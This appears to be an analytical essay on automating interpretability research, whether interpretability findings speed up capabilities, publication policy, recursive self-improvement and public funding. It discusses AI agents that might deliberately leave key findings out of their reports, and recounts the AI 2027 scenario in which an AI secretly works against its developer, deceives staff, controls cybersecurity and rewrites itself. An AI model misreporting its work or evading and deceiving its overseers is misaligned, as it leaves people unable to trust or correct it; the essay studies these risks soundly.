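Choosing what to label is a different task from labelling it. In all three studies, researchers gave the agents a circuit to explain or a concept to find. An auditor looking for a hidden aim may not know which concept to look for, or whether features are the right units. Ten thousand agents labelling SAE features wouldn't have discovered that ordinary probes detect harmful requests better, because someone had to think of comparing the two methods.

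Checking an explanation can also require an idea nobody has had yet. Nanda gave an example in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to have changed what the model knew, since it even gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. Later, other researchers told an edited model that they loved the Eiffel Tower and asked where Barack Obama was born, and it answered "Rome".

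Nanda compares the model's knowledge to a database. The researchers might have replaced the old record or added a new one so strong that it overrode everything else. Both explanations predict the train directions, so repeating that test wouldn't have distinguished them. Agents could learn to invent questions like the one about Obama, but Khan and colleagues found them weakest at this part of the cycle.

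AI does much better at research when it can tell whether it has succeeded. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a similar success on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

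Anthropic has seen the same in its search for jailbreaks, where a successful attack is easy to recognise. Its automated system took one or two days to match or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons, whereas its earlier contests for people had lasted weeks or months.

Interpretability methods can be scored in many ways, but a bad explanation can still score highly, as Google DeepMind's team found with its sparse autoencoders (SAEs). AI agents could optimise for such scores much faster than people can. Chen and colleagues avoided hard-to-supervise problems partly for this reason, citing an argument that an automated researcher is more dangerous where flawed human judgement fails to catch its errors.

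One way around this is to make interpretability more like the tasks that AI already learns well. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes Transluce's plan to train a specialised AI on a large collection of experiments on another model. Reinforcement learning would then reward it for solving oversight tasks whose answers a program can verify. Finally, it would learn to answer questions in plain English, such as whether the other model has a hidden aim. If this works, more data and computing power could improve interpretability, as they have improved chatbots. But nobody has verified answers about the hidden aims of real models, so the specialised AI would have to learn from questions whose answers people can check and then correctly answer questions where they can't.

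The steps that AI can't yet do well will limit the speedup. Even if agents did their part instantly, they would have to take over at least two-thirds of the work for the whole field to go three times as fast, and at least seven-eighths for it to go eight times as fast. Labelling alone is unlikely to make up that much of the work, so agents would also need to take over much of the choosing and checking.

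### When capabilities speed up as well

The same agents can also help to build more capable models. Suppose that, at the old pace, the brain scan needs five more years of work and the country of geniuses needs two. The outcome depends on which kind of research AI speeds up more:

| Speedup of interpretability | Speedup of capabilities | Scan ready in | Geniuses arrive in | Wait for the scan | AI progress during the wait, at the old pace |
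|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 years | 2 years | 3 years | 3 years' worth |
| 3 times | 3 times | 20 months | 8 months | 12 months | 3 years' worth |
| 3 times | 2 times | 20 months | 12 months | 8 months | 16 months' worth |
| 5 times | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | None | None |

If interpretability and capability research both become three times as fast, the wait for interpretability shrinks from three years to one, but AI advances just as far in that time. Interpretability catches up only if its speedup is two and a half times that of capability research. AI labour doesn't guarantee this and could widen the gap.

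Interpretability may gain more from AI agents than capability research does. Amodei points out that researchers can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources, so extra labour could be very useful. Capability research often needs large training runs, which agents can't hurry much. Interpretability is also a small field, so a company could multiply the effort on it by assigning it a modest share of its agents.

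On the other hand, capability researchers have scores that agents can work to improve, and companies have a strong commercial reason to give those researchers agents. Interpretability researchers also have to keep up with new models. Each natural language autoencoder works for only one model, so a company that releases models twice as often has to train these tools twice as often. Some lessons carry over, but researchers still have to test a detector on each new model, even if it worked on the previous one.

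Companies or governments could also close the gap by slowing capabilities progress. Anthropic warns that automated AI research could outpace safety measures, and it plans by 15 January 2027 to publish options for controlling the pace. In Amodei's essay, export controls serve a similar purpose by making a delay feasible. A delay would help most if companies used it to put more AI agents to work on interpretability.

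Relying on agents also means trusting advanced models to do the research, when people want interpretability partly because they can't be sure such models are honest. An agent could deliberately leave the most important feature out of its report, or it might miss the feature because it has the same blind spots as the model it studies. Researchers can repeat some of the experiments themselves or give the same question to agents from different companies, but doing this thoroughly would use up some of the time that the agents saved.

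Nanda is pessimistic about what people can achieve without AI's help. He once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully, but Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers that vision "probably dead", because the obstacles are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to release human-level AI. Nanda used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one. Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be useful alongside other safeguards. This is a lower standard than the scan, and the field has a better chance of meeting it soon.

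But Nanda makes an exception for research done by AIs. He wrote in 2025 that thousands of years' worth of interpretability research by brilliant AIs would be "a crazy anomaly that I can't reason well about", and that it seemed reasonably likely to happen before superintelligence. It could produce unexpected breakthroughs, or make it practical to inspect every feature of an SAE in detail. This is a good reason to doubt any confident forecast, including Amodei's five to ten years, but it doesn't make success likely. Nanda would give priority to using such AIs to oversee and control other AIs, and he was unsure which kinds of safety research they would find most promising, so they might not choose interpretability.

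## Whether success would be dangerous, and whether to publish

Thousands of years' worth of interpretability research could teach companies to build more powerful models as well as to check them. Nate Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, asked researchers to prepare for this. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, supports interpretability. He wanted the field to grow, which secrecy would hinder, and he guessed that it was not then close to findings that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if the field ever made a real difference to safety, it would find serious capability improvements first. He thought researchers should start working in private before that happened.

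The argument for withholding results depends on four claims:

1. People who understand neural networks better can make them more capable.
2. Developers would use that understanding sooner than safety researchers would.
3. The harm from more capable models would outweigh the gain in safety.
4. Withholding the results would prevent the harm.

Someone who gave each of the four claims a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance that the whole argument holds at only 24%. That could still justify caution about a finding with very large effects, but it would hardly justify caution about every paper on attention heads.

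### From understanding to capability

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Marius Hobbhahn and LawrenceC, 2023) describes three ways interpretability could improve capabilities. An attempt to make a network more readable might also make it work better. A finding might inspire someone else's design, as work on induction heads did with H3. Better tools might also shorten development, since a developer who could reliably check whether a model had learned a concept would need fewer attempts to teach it. Worries about H3 were one reason for writing the post, according to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*.

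In 2023, Hobbhahn and LawrenceC knew of no network that had become more capable because researchers had made it more readable. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers they consulted, pointed out that techniques for making networks more readable tend to make them worse at their task. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC also accepted that most advances in AI had come from high-level ideas and trial and error. But they suspected that interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it was not yet good enough to be much use for anything.

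Lucius Bushnaq, whom they also consulted, went further. He thought solving alignment would probably require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without any training, that performed about as well as GPT-2. He believed people had found current designs mostly by guesswork, so he saw little reason to think those designs were near the limit of what the hardware and data allow. He thought anyone who could write GPT-2 by hand could probably design something much better.

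The record since then fits both views. Interpretability has contributed to perhaps five published improvements, and those whose value can be converted into time are worth at most a few months each. We would expect this if interpretability had little to offer capabilities, but also if it were still immature. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC warn that a run of harmless papers should not reassure us, because a few findings probably account for most of the effect on capabilities. Their example is a breakthrough in understanding superposition that makes transformers ten times cheaper to run. If the same gain applied to training, and efficiency would otherwise triple each year, it would be worth about two years of progress. Nobody has made such a discovery, and if Cammarata is right that neurons are mostly clean, there may be less to discover about superposition.

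*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) uses a real example, DeepMind's Chinchilla. Researchers worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power, then used the answer to train one that outperformed its competitors. This is a good example of understanding leading to capability, but a poor one for interpretability, because the researchers trained many models and compared their losses, which doesn't require looking inside any of them.

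Some influence wouldn't show up in citations. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and LawrenceC's post, one commenter argued that Chris Olah's articles on the insides of neural networks had taught a generation of engineers how to think about them. Another expected good engineers to recommend reading about debugging and software libraries instead. They discussed a bet on whether any of Olah's interpretability articles would make the top ten in a survey of such engineers, which the first commenter would take only at odds of two to one. Even if an article made the list, that wouldn't show that the engineers who read it built better models.

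### Who would use the results first

People on both sides of the argument point out that far more researchers work on capabilities than on safety. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC worry that most people who read a widely published result will care more about improving models than about alignment. A commenter on their post argues that because so few people work on interpretability, a useful paper speeds up their work by a much larger proportion than it speeds up capabilities work.

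Which of them is right depends on what a paper contains. Suppose 150 people work on interpretability and 15,000 on capabilities, and a new tool saves each group 15 person-years of work. That is a tenth of a year for each interpretability researcher and a thousandth of a year for each capability researcher. The capability researchers would have to save a hundred times as much work in total to gain as much per person. But a design that needs 10% less compute saves 10% for everyone who uses it, however many people that is. This comparison supports publishing tools, but not methods that reduce training compute.

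Developers also have an advantage because they can benefit from understanding a small part of a model. Once someone had explained attention sinks, engineers could fix the problem without knowing what the rest of the network did. A safety researcher who wants to rule out a hidden aim has to account for almost all of the model. *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, the summary of a talk at MIT, predicts for similar reasons that most mechanistic interpretability will lead to capabilities instead of oversight. The speaker expects advanced AI to learn as it goes and to do much of its thinking outside the network, through its interactions with the world. If so, even a complete account of the network would leave out much of what an overseer needs to know.

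This is a good argument about proving a model safe, but safety researchers also use partial understanding for more modest purposes. For example, Google DeepMind and Anthropic screen real traffic with probes that reveal almost nothing about how the model works. The public record doesn't clearly show that developers have benefited from interpretability sooner than safety staff, and at some companies the two groups are colleagues who use the same tools.

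### Six months sooner

The best-known reply to Soares's post is a comment by the forum user 1a3orn. Soares wrote mainly about insights, but 1a3orn sees interpretability as a technology that improves through use, like cars, guns or the software library PyTorch. Thousands of people improved PyTorch by complaining, adding options and rewriting parts of it. If interpretability advances in the same way, secrecy would prevent most of the improvement.

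1a3orn accepted that good public interpretability tools would probably increase capabilities too. 1a3orn imagined a world where, after five years, the tools had brought capabilities forward by six months, but everyone could look inside their models fairly easily and did so to improve them. 1a3orn would prefer that world to one where capabilities arrived six months later and no such tools existed.

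The six months are an illustration, not an estimate, but we can use them to work out how much openness would have to speed up interpretability. In the earlier illustration, Amodei's "MRI for AI" needed five more years of work. To keep the same gap between the scan and powerful AI, openness would have to cut that by six months, which means making the field about 11% faster (60 ÷ 54 ≈ 1.11). Other work, such as improving computer security or writing laws, would also lose six months without gaining much from the tools, so the speedup would have to be larger to make up for that. Still, researchers would probably lose much more than a tenth of their speed if they couldn't use or criticise each other's work.

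The result of the calculation is different if a discovery brings powerful AI forward by two years. The field would then have to finish five years of work in three, so it would need to go 1.67 times as fast. One paper is very unlikely to speed the field up that much unless it also solves much of interpretability.

Gains that come from understanding models might be safer than gains from trial and error. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC imagine a discovery that makes transformers both more efficient and easier to interpret, so developers might build models that people understand better. But they also expect developers to quickly combine the new design with changes found by trial and error, which would make the models harder to interpret again.

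### What secrecy could achieve

Withholding a result delays other people only until they find it themselves. If either of the two groups behind the sparse autoencoder results of autumn 2023 had not published, the field would have learned the method from the other at almost the same time.

The 2023 post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* warned against letting advanced AI study its own workings. Its author took it down after a reader pointed out that it might give somebody the idea of doing so. About twelve days after writing the original, the author published an expanded version because OpenAI had just announced that it was using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2.

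Secrecy also has drawbacks beyond slowing research. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC note that publication exposes mistakes, attracts newcomers and lets researchers without well-known employers prove themselves. Mckernon and Shovelain add that if cautious people leave the field, companies may carry on the work less carefully. Some academics would be happy to study either interpretability or capabilities, and would publish their work either way. One commenter, who teaches mathematics at the University of Melbourne, would rather recruit them to interpretability, even though they will prefer topics useful for both.

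Hobbhahn and LawrenceC recommend choosing how widely to share a result based on its risk. A researcher who discovers something about how networks learn could first show it to a few trusted people, then decide whether to post it on a forum, publish a paper or present it at a conference. They see little capability risk in detection methods such as probes, and very little in finding one more circuit. Soares similarly favours a network of researchers at different organisations who share freely among themselves and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. Neither proposal explains how to enforce such a promise when a member's employer is competing to build a better model.

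Another reason to keep some results private applies most to the detection methods that carry little capability risk. If a company publishes its best test for deception, other developers might train their models against it until it stops working. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC compare this to leaking the answers to an exam. Descriptions of the test might also end up in future models' training data. Protecting tests seems a better reason for secrecy than the fear of helping capabilities, because it requires hiding only the details of a few tests, and only from the people and models that could exploit them.

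Neel Nanda, whom they also consulted, cares more about which research people choose. He thought that a researcher whose result would be harmful to publish should usually have worked on something else. He would be sad if making models better became the way to win admiration in the field, but he didn't want newcomers to be paralysed by worry about indirect effects. He thought that using interpretability to steer a model's training would probably help both capabilities and alignment, and that it was important to test. Goodfire has since done this and published the results.

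In the comments, someone asked whether it would be right to release a tool that explained every circuit in a network in terms anyone could follow. The reply was that this case is unclear, because the main reason to publish is to speed up interpretability, and with such a tool interpretability would have more or less succeeded. This is close to Soares's view that openness makes sense now but may not later. It is hard to notice when to stop publishing, and nobody can take back a paper that people have already read.

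### An AI that edits itself

The claim that understanding a network leads to capability is most alarming when the network understands itself. The idea that AI could improve itself is old. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the term "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines. People now call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for two different things.

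Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects to applying the term whenever AI automates AI research. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed recursive self-improvement in 2008, he meant a system that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. Lermen gives the example of a model that finds its working memory too small for research and enlarges it directly. Current models can't do this because they have no special insight into their own workings. An AI doing research might know that its memory is too small, but it would have to find a remedy by experiment, as a person would.

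In the 2025 discussion of Lermen's post, a commenter proposed calling the two kinds introspective and extrospective:

| | Introspective | Extrospective |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A system examines its own thinking and alters it | AI systems do the kind of research that people do on models |
| What the system needs | Knowledge of how its own network works | The skills of an AI researcher |
| Where people could monitor it | Mainly in the system's own activations and reasoning | In code, experiments and written results |
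| What may happen to its goals | It may know how they are stored and preserve them | They may drift with each new generation |

*What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* similarly distinguishes "hard" from "easy" self-improvement, but counts it as hard only if it changes more than the values of the weights. If an AI used interpretability just to correct its own weights, its self-improvement would be introspective but not hard.

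Extrospective improvement is well under way. By mid-2026 Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, according to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026). Lermen expects this kind of research to speed up AI substantially, but thinks introspective improvement would very likely be much faster, because the system would get feedback on each change without the delays of ordinary research. He expects people to lose control eventually in either case. Interpretability could supply the self-knowledge that introspective improvement needs and AI systems now lack.

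The distinction between people modifying a model and a model modifying itself is already a little unclear. Anthropic's researchers changed Claude's rhyme by editing a description of its activations, using a natural language autoencoder built from copies of Claude. The researchers chose the edit, but an AI agent could have done so.

A network can also change itself without understanding anything. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that learns in training how to keep rewriting all of its weights as it runs. Self-modification is therefore possible in principle, but it is unclear whether a large model could make itself much better by analysing its own circuits.

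### Millions of small jobs

Another commenter on Lermen's post thought interpretability was particularly well suited to AI workers, because AI was good at simple, repetitive tasks but bad at big conceptual breakthroughs. The commenter suggested that people could tell an interpretable AI to look at millions of tiny circuits in its own network and adjust each one to improve its performance. A different commenter thought that one of the most likely immediate causes of a catastrophe was a good set of interpretability tools that AI systems can use on themselves.

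The part about reading is plausible, because thousands of agents can divide up the labelling. The part about adjusting is weaker, because ordinary training already makes small improvements everywhere at once. An agent that adjusted one circuit at a time would have to find improvements that training had missed and check that none of them damaged something else. To gain much, it would probably need to make large changes that training can't reach by small steps. That requires conceptual insight, which the commenter thought AI lacked, although this description of AI has become less accurate since 2025.

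*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* considers a large change, in which an AI works out the algorithms its network has learned and rewrites them as ordinary code. The AI could then improve the code by reasoning about it, with little more than "pen and paper", instead of needing another expensive training run. Limits on computing power and data would no longer hold it back. It could also edit itself directly, so it wouldn't have to train a successor that might not share its goals. The author fears that whatever made the original AI safe wouldn't survive such a rapid change.

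The author's best evidence is the small transformer that learned a roundabout method for modular addition. A programmer who understood the task could write about three lines of low-level code that do it faster and more accurately. If large models use many such methods, replacing them could save a lot of computation.

A commenter who had worked on neural networks for a couple of decades replied that arithmetic is the exception. It has a short, exact rule, but recognising a face or judging which plan is promising depends on a huge number of loose associations, and a network may already be an efficient way to store them. The search procedure people use in planning might become simple code, but the judgement that guides it would stay in the network. A fixed program also can't keep learning as a network can, unless someone finds an equally good way to update it. The author said the shakiest assumption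 was perhaps that such code would run efficiently, though the argument requires replacing only parts of the network.

Another objection is that a network may be unable to represent itself in full. If superposition lets a network act like a much larger one, understanding it would take a larger network, which would take an even larger one to understand, and so on. The author answered that researchers can interpret networks piece by piece. That seems right for repairs. To improve the circuit for multiplication, an AI needs to know that circuit and whatever uses its output, and it can keep notes on the rest in a file. Rewriting the whole network as code is much harder, because a mistake about how the pieces interact could ruin the result.

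Direct editing has also achieved little so far. One participant in the Lermen discussion asked why that should change, when computing power, human research and experiments have driven almost all progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* (2025) acknowledges that editing a single fact often damages a model's other abilities. Amplifying one layer of Mamba improved its results on some short tests but didn't make it a better model overall. These results come from crude tools and don't tell us much about what good tools could do, but they do mean that the fear of a self-editing AI is based on a forecast about interpretability rather than on its record so far.

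The 2023 post proposed banning AI companies from letting their models study themselves, and opposed having intelligent machines automate interpretability at all. The field has done the opposite, though some of the new proposals keep people in charge of the changes. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) plans a system that would let experts in a subject question a model and order specific corrections without knowing how AI works. A doctor, for instance, could have the model stop relying on an irrelevant symptom. Mckernon and Shovelain consider tools that explain AI to people much safer than tools that explain it to AI, but a system that turns a plain request into a correct edit would work just as well if an AI made the request.

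### The part interpretability plays in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes the best-known story of an AI that rewrites itself. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds increasingly capable AI systems. Its staff would need mechanistic interpretability to find out whether one of these systems is really committed to honesty, but the techniques aren't advanced enough.

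OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which secretly works against the company. Tracing Agent-4's computation from the bottom up is too hard even for the AI assigned to monitor it. Probes do somewhat better, showing that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. But they also raise false alarms, and a rival Chinese company is only two months behind. In the worse of the scenario's two endings, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

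In November 2027 of the scenario, Agent-4 works out how its own mind functions. It starts with tiny networks, turns what it learns into more efficient algorithms, finds out which techniques work on larger models, and finally applies them to itself. The result is Agent-5, which is partly a neural network and partly readable code, and much more capable. The scenario gives two reasons for this leap. Training improves a network only in small steps, so the network can get stuck with a design that no small step improves. Training also tends to produce many narrow tricks where one general method would do better. An AI that understood its network could replace its clumsy arithmetic with a built-in exact calculator, and perhaps do something similar for more complicated kinds of thinking.

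These reasons are sensible, and they explain why editing might become more useful in future. But the scenario assumes that Agent-4 keeps trying until it finds techniques that work on large models, which researchers have failed to do. It also has 300,000 superhuman copies of Agent-4 running at 60 times human speed, equivalent to 18 million researchers even if each copy were only as good as a person. Goodfire guessed that the field has fewer than 150 researchers. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this part of the story guesswork about systems more capable than any person, and they aren't particularly attached to it.

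The scenario gives little support to withholding today's papers. Agent-4 does the decisive research itself, and would presumably have succeeded without a head start from human researchers. It is also dangerous before it understands its own mind, since it is already deceiving OpenBrain's staff and running the company's cybersecurity. With better interpretability a few months earlier, those staff might have had the proof they needed to win the vote.

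### The case for public funding

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, wants the US government to speed up interpretability research. Amodei made a similar call, and the Federation cites his estimate that the field needs five to ten years, alongside forecasts of human-level AI by 2027. If the estimate and the forecasts are right, officials will have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind other countries.

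The argument from national advantage is mainly about trust. In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security warned that if AI systems are unreliable, leaders won't adopt them, Congress won't fund them and the public won't support them. The Federation thinks interpretability could help the government use AI with justified confidence in military, intelligence and other high-stakes work. It could help developers correct outdated facts in a model, remove secrets the model has memorised and block jailbreaks, with less damage to the model's other abilities.

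The Federation makes three recommendations. The government should make interpretability a priority in its national research plan and fund it through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy the resulting tools. Agencies should sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to look for security weaknesses and study their causes. Agencies buying AI for important uses should also prefer systems that people can understand better.

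The preference for interpretable systems would require a way to rank them, which paying for research would not. The Federation admits that such a ranking is currently hard to define and that standard measures may be premature. With large contracts at stake, companies would try to raise whatever score the government chose, and a model can get an excellent reconstruction score without anyone understanding it.

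Soares and the Federation agree that success would make AI more useful, but Soares sees some of that as a drawback. If officials trusted AI more, they would use it for more important work, and the extra money would help companies build stronger models. The Federation treats this as a benefit and doesn't weigh the risk of speeding up capabilities. It also doesn't explain how publicly funded research would give the United States a lasting advantage, since Chinese companies can use any published results, and keeping results private would lose the field most of what public money could buy.

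Public funding makes most sense for work that is needed for safety but that companies have little reason to do, such as testing whether explanations are correct or checking for hidden aims. Such work is useful even if several countries have it, and it is less risky than looking for more efficient designs. The Federation itself wants interpretability to be part of a strategy that also includes testing and controlling models.

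### What laboratories do about publishing

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, says the company generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. It classes mechanistic interpretability as "alignment science" and doesn't state the same restriction for it. The company has since published its work on features, circuits, natural language autoencoders and the J-lens, and released a free library for circuit tracing. This autumn it redacted much of METR's evidence about how fast Anthropic's research is going.

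The two categories can overlap. Anthropic counts anything that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research, so an interpretability finding that cut the cost of training would belong to both. The policy doesn't mention this case. In the 2023 discussion, one commenter suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to produce findings that would help the rest of the company build better models. Another thought the team was probably almost completely free to choose its own research, but neither offered direct evidence.

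Other companies have also published work that is useful for their products. Google DeepMind explained how it made probes reliable enough for Gemini, and Goodfire has published methods for using a model's internals in training. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial reason to show customers what its methods can do, and perhaps also to keep the best ones private.

Anthropic's policy makes the public record harder to interpret. If its interpretability team had found a way to train models with much less compute, the company would have both a stated reason and a commercial reason not to publish it. The published gains are small, but a careful laboratory wouldn't publish the findings that Soares worried about most.
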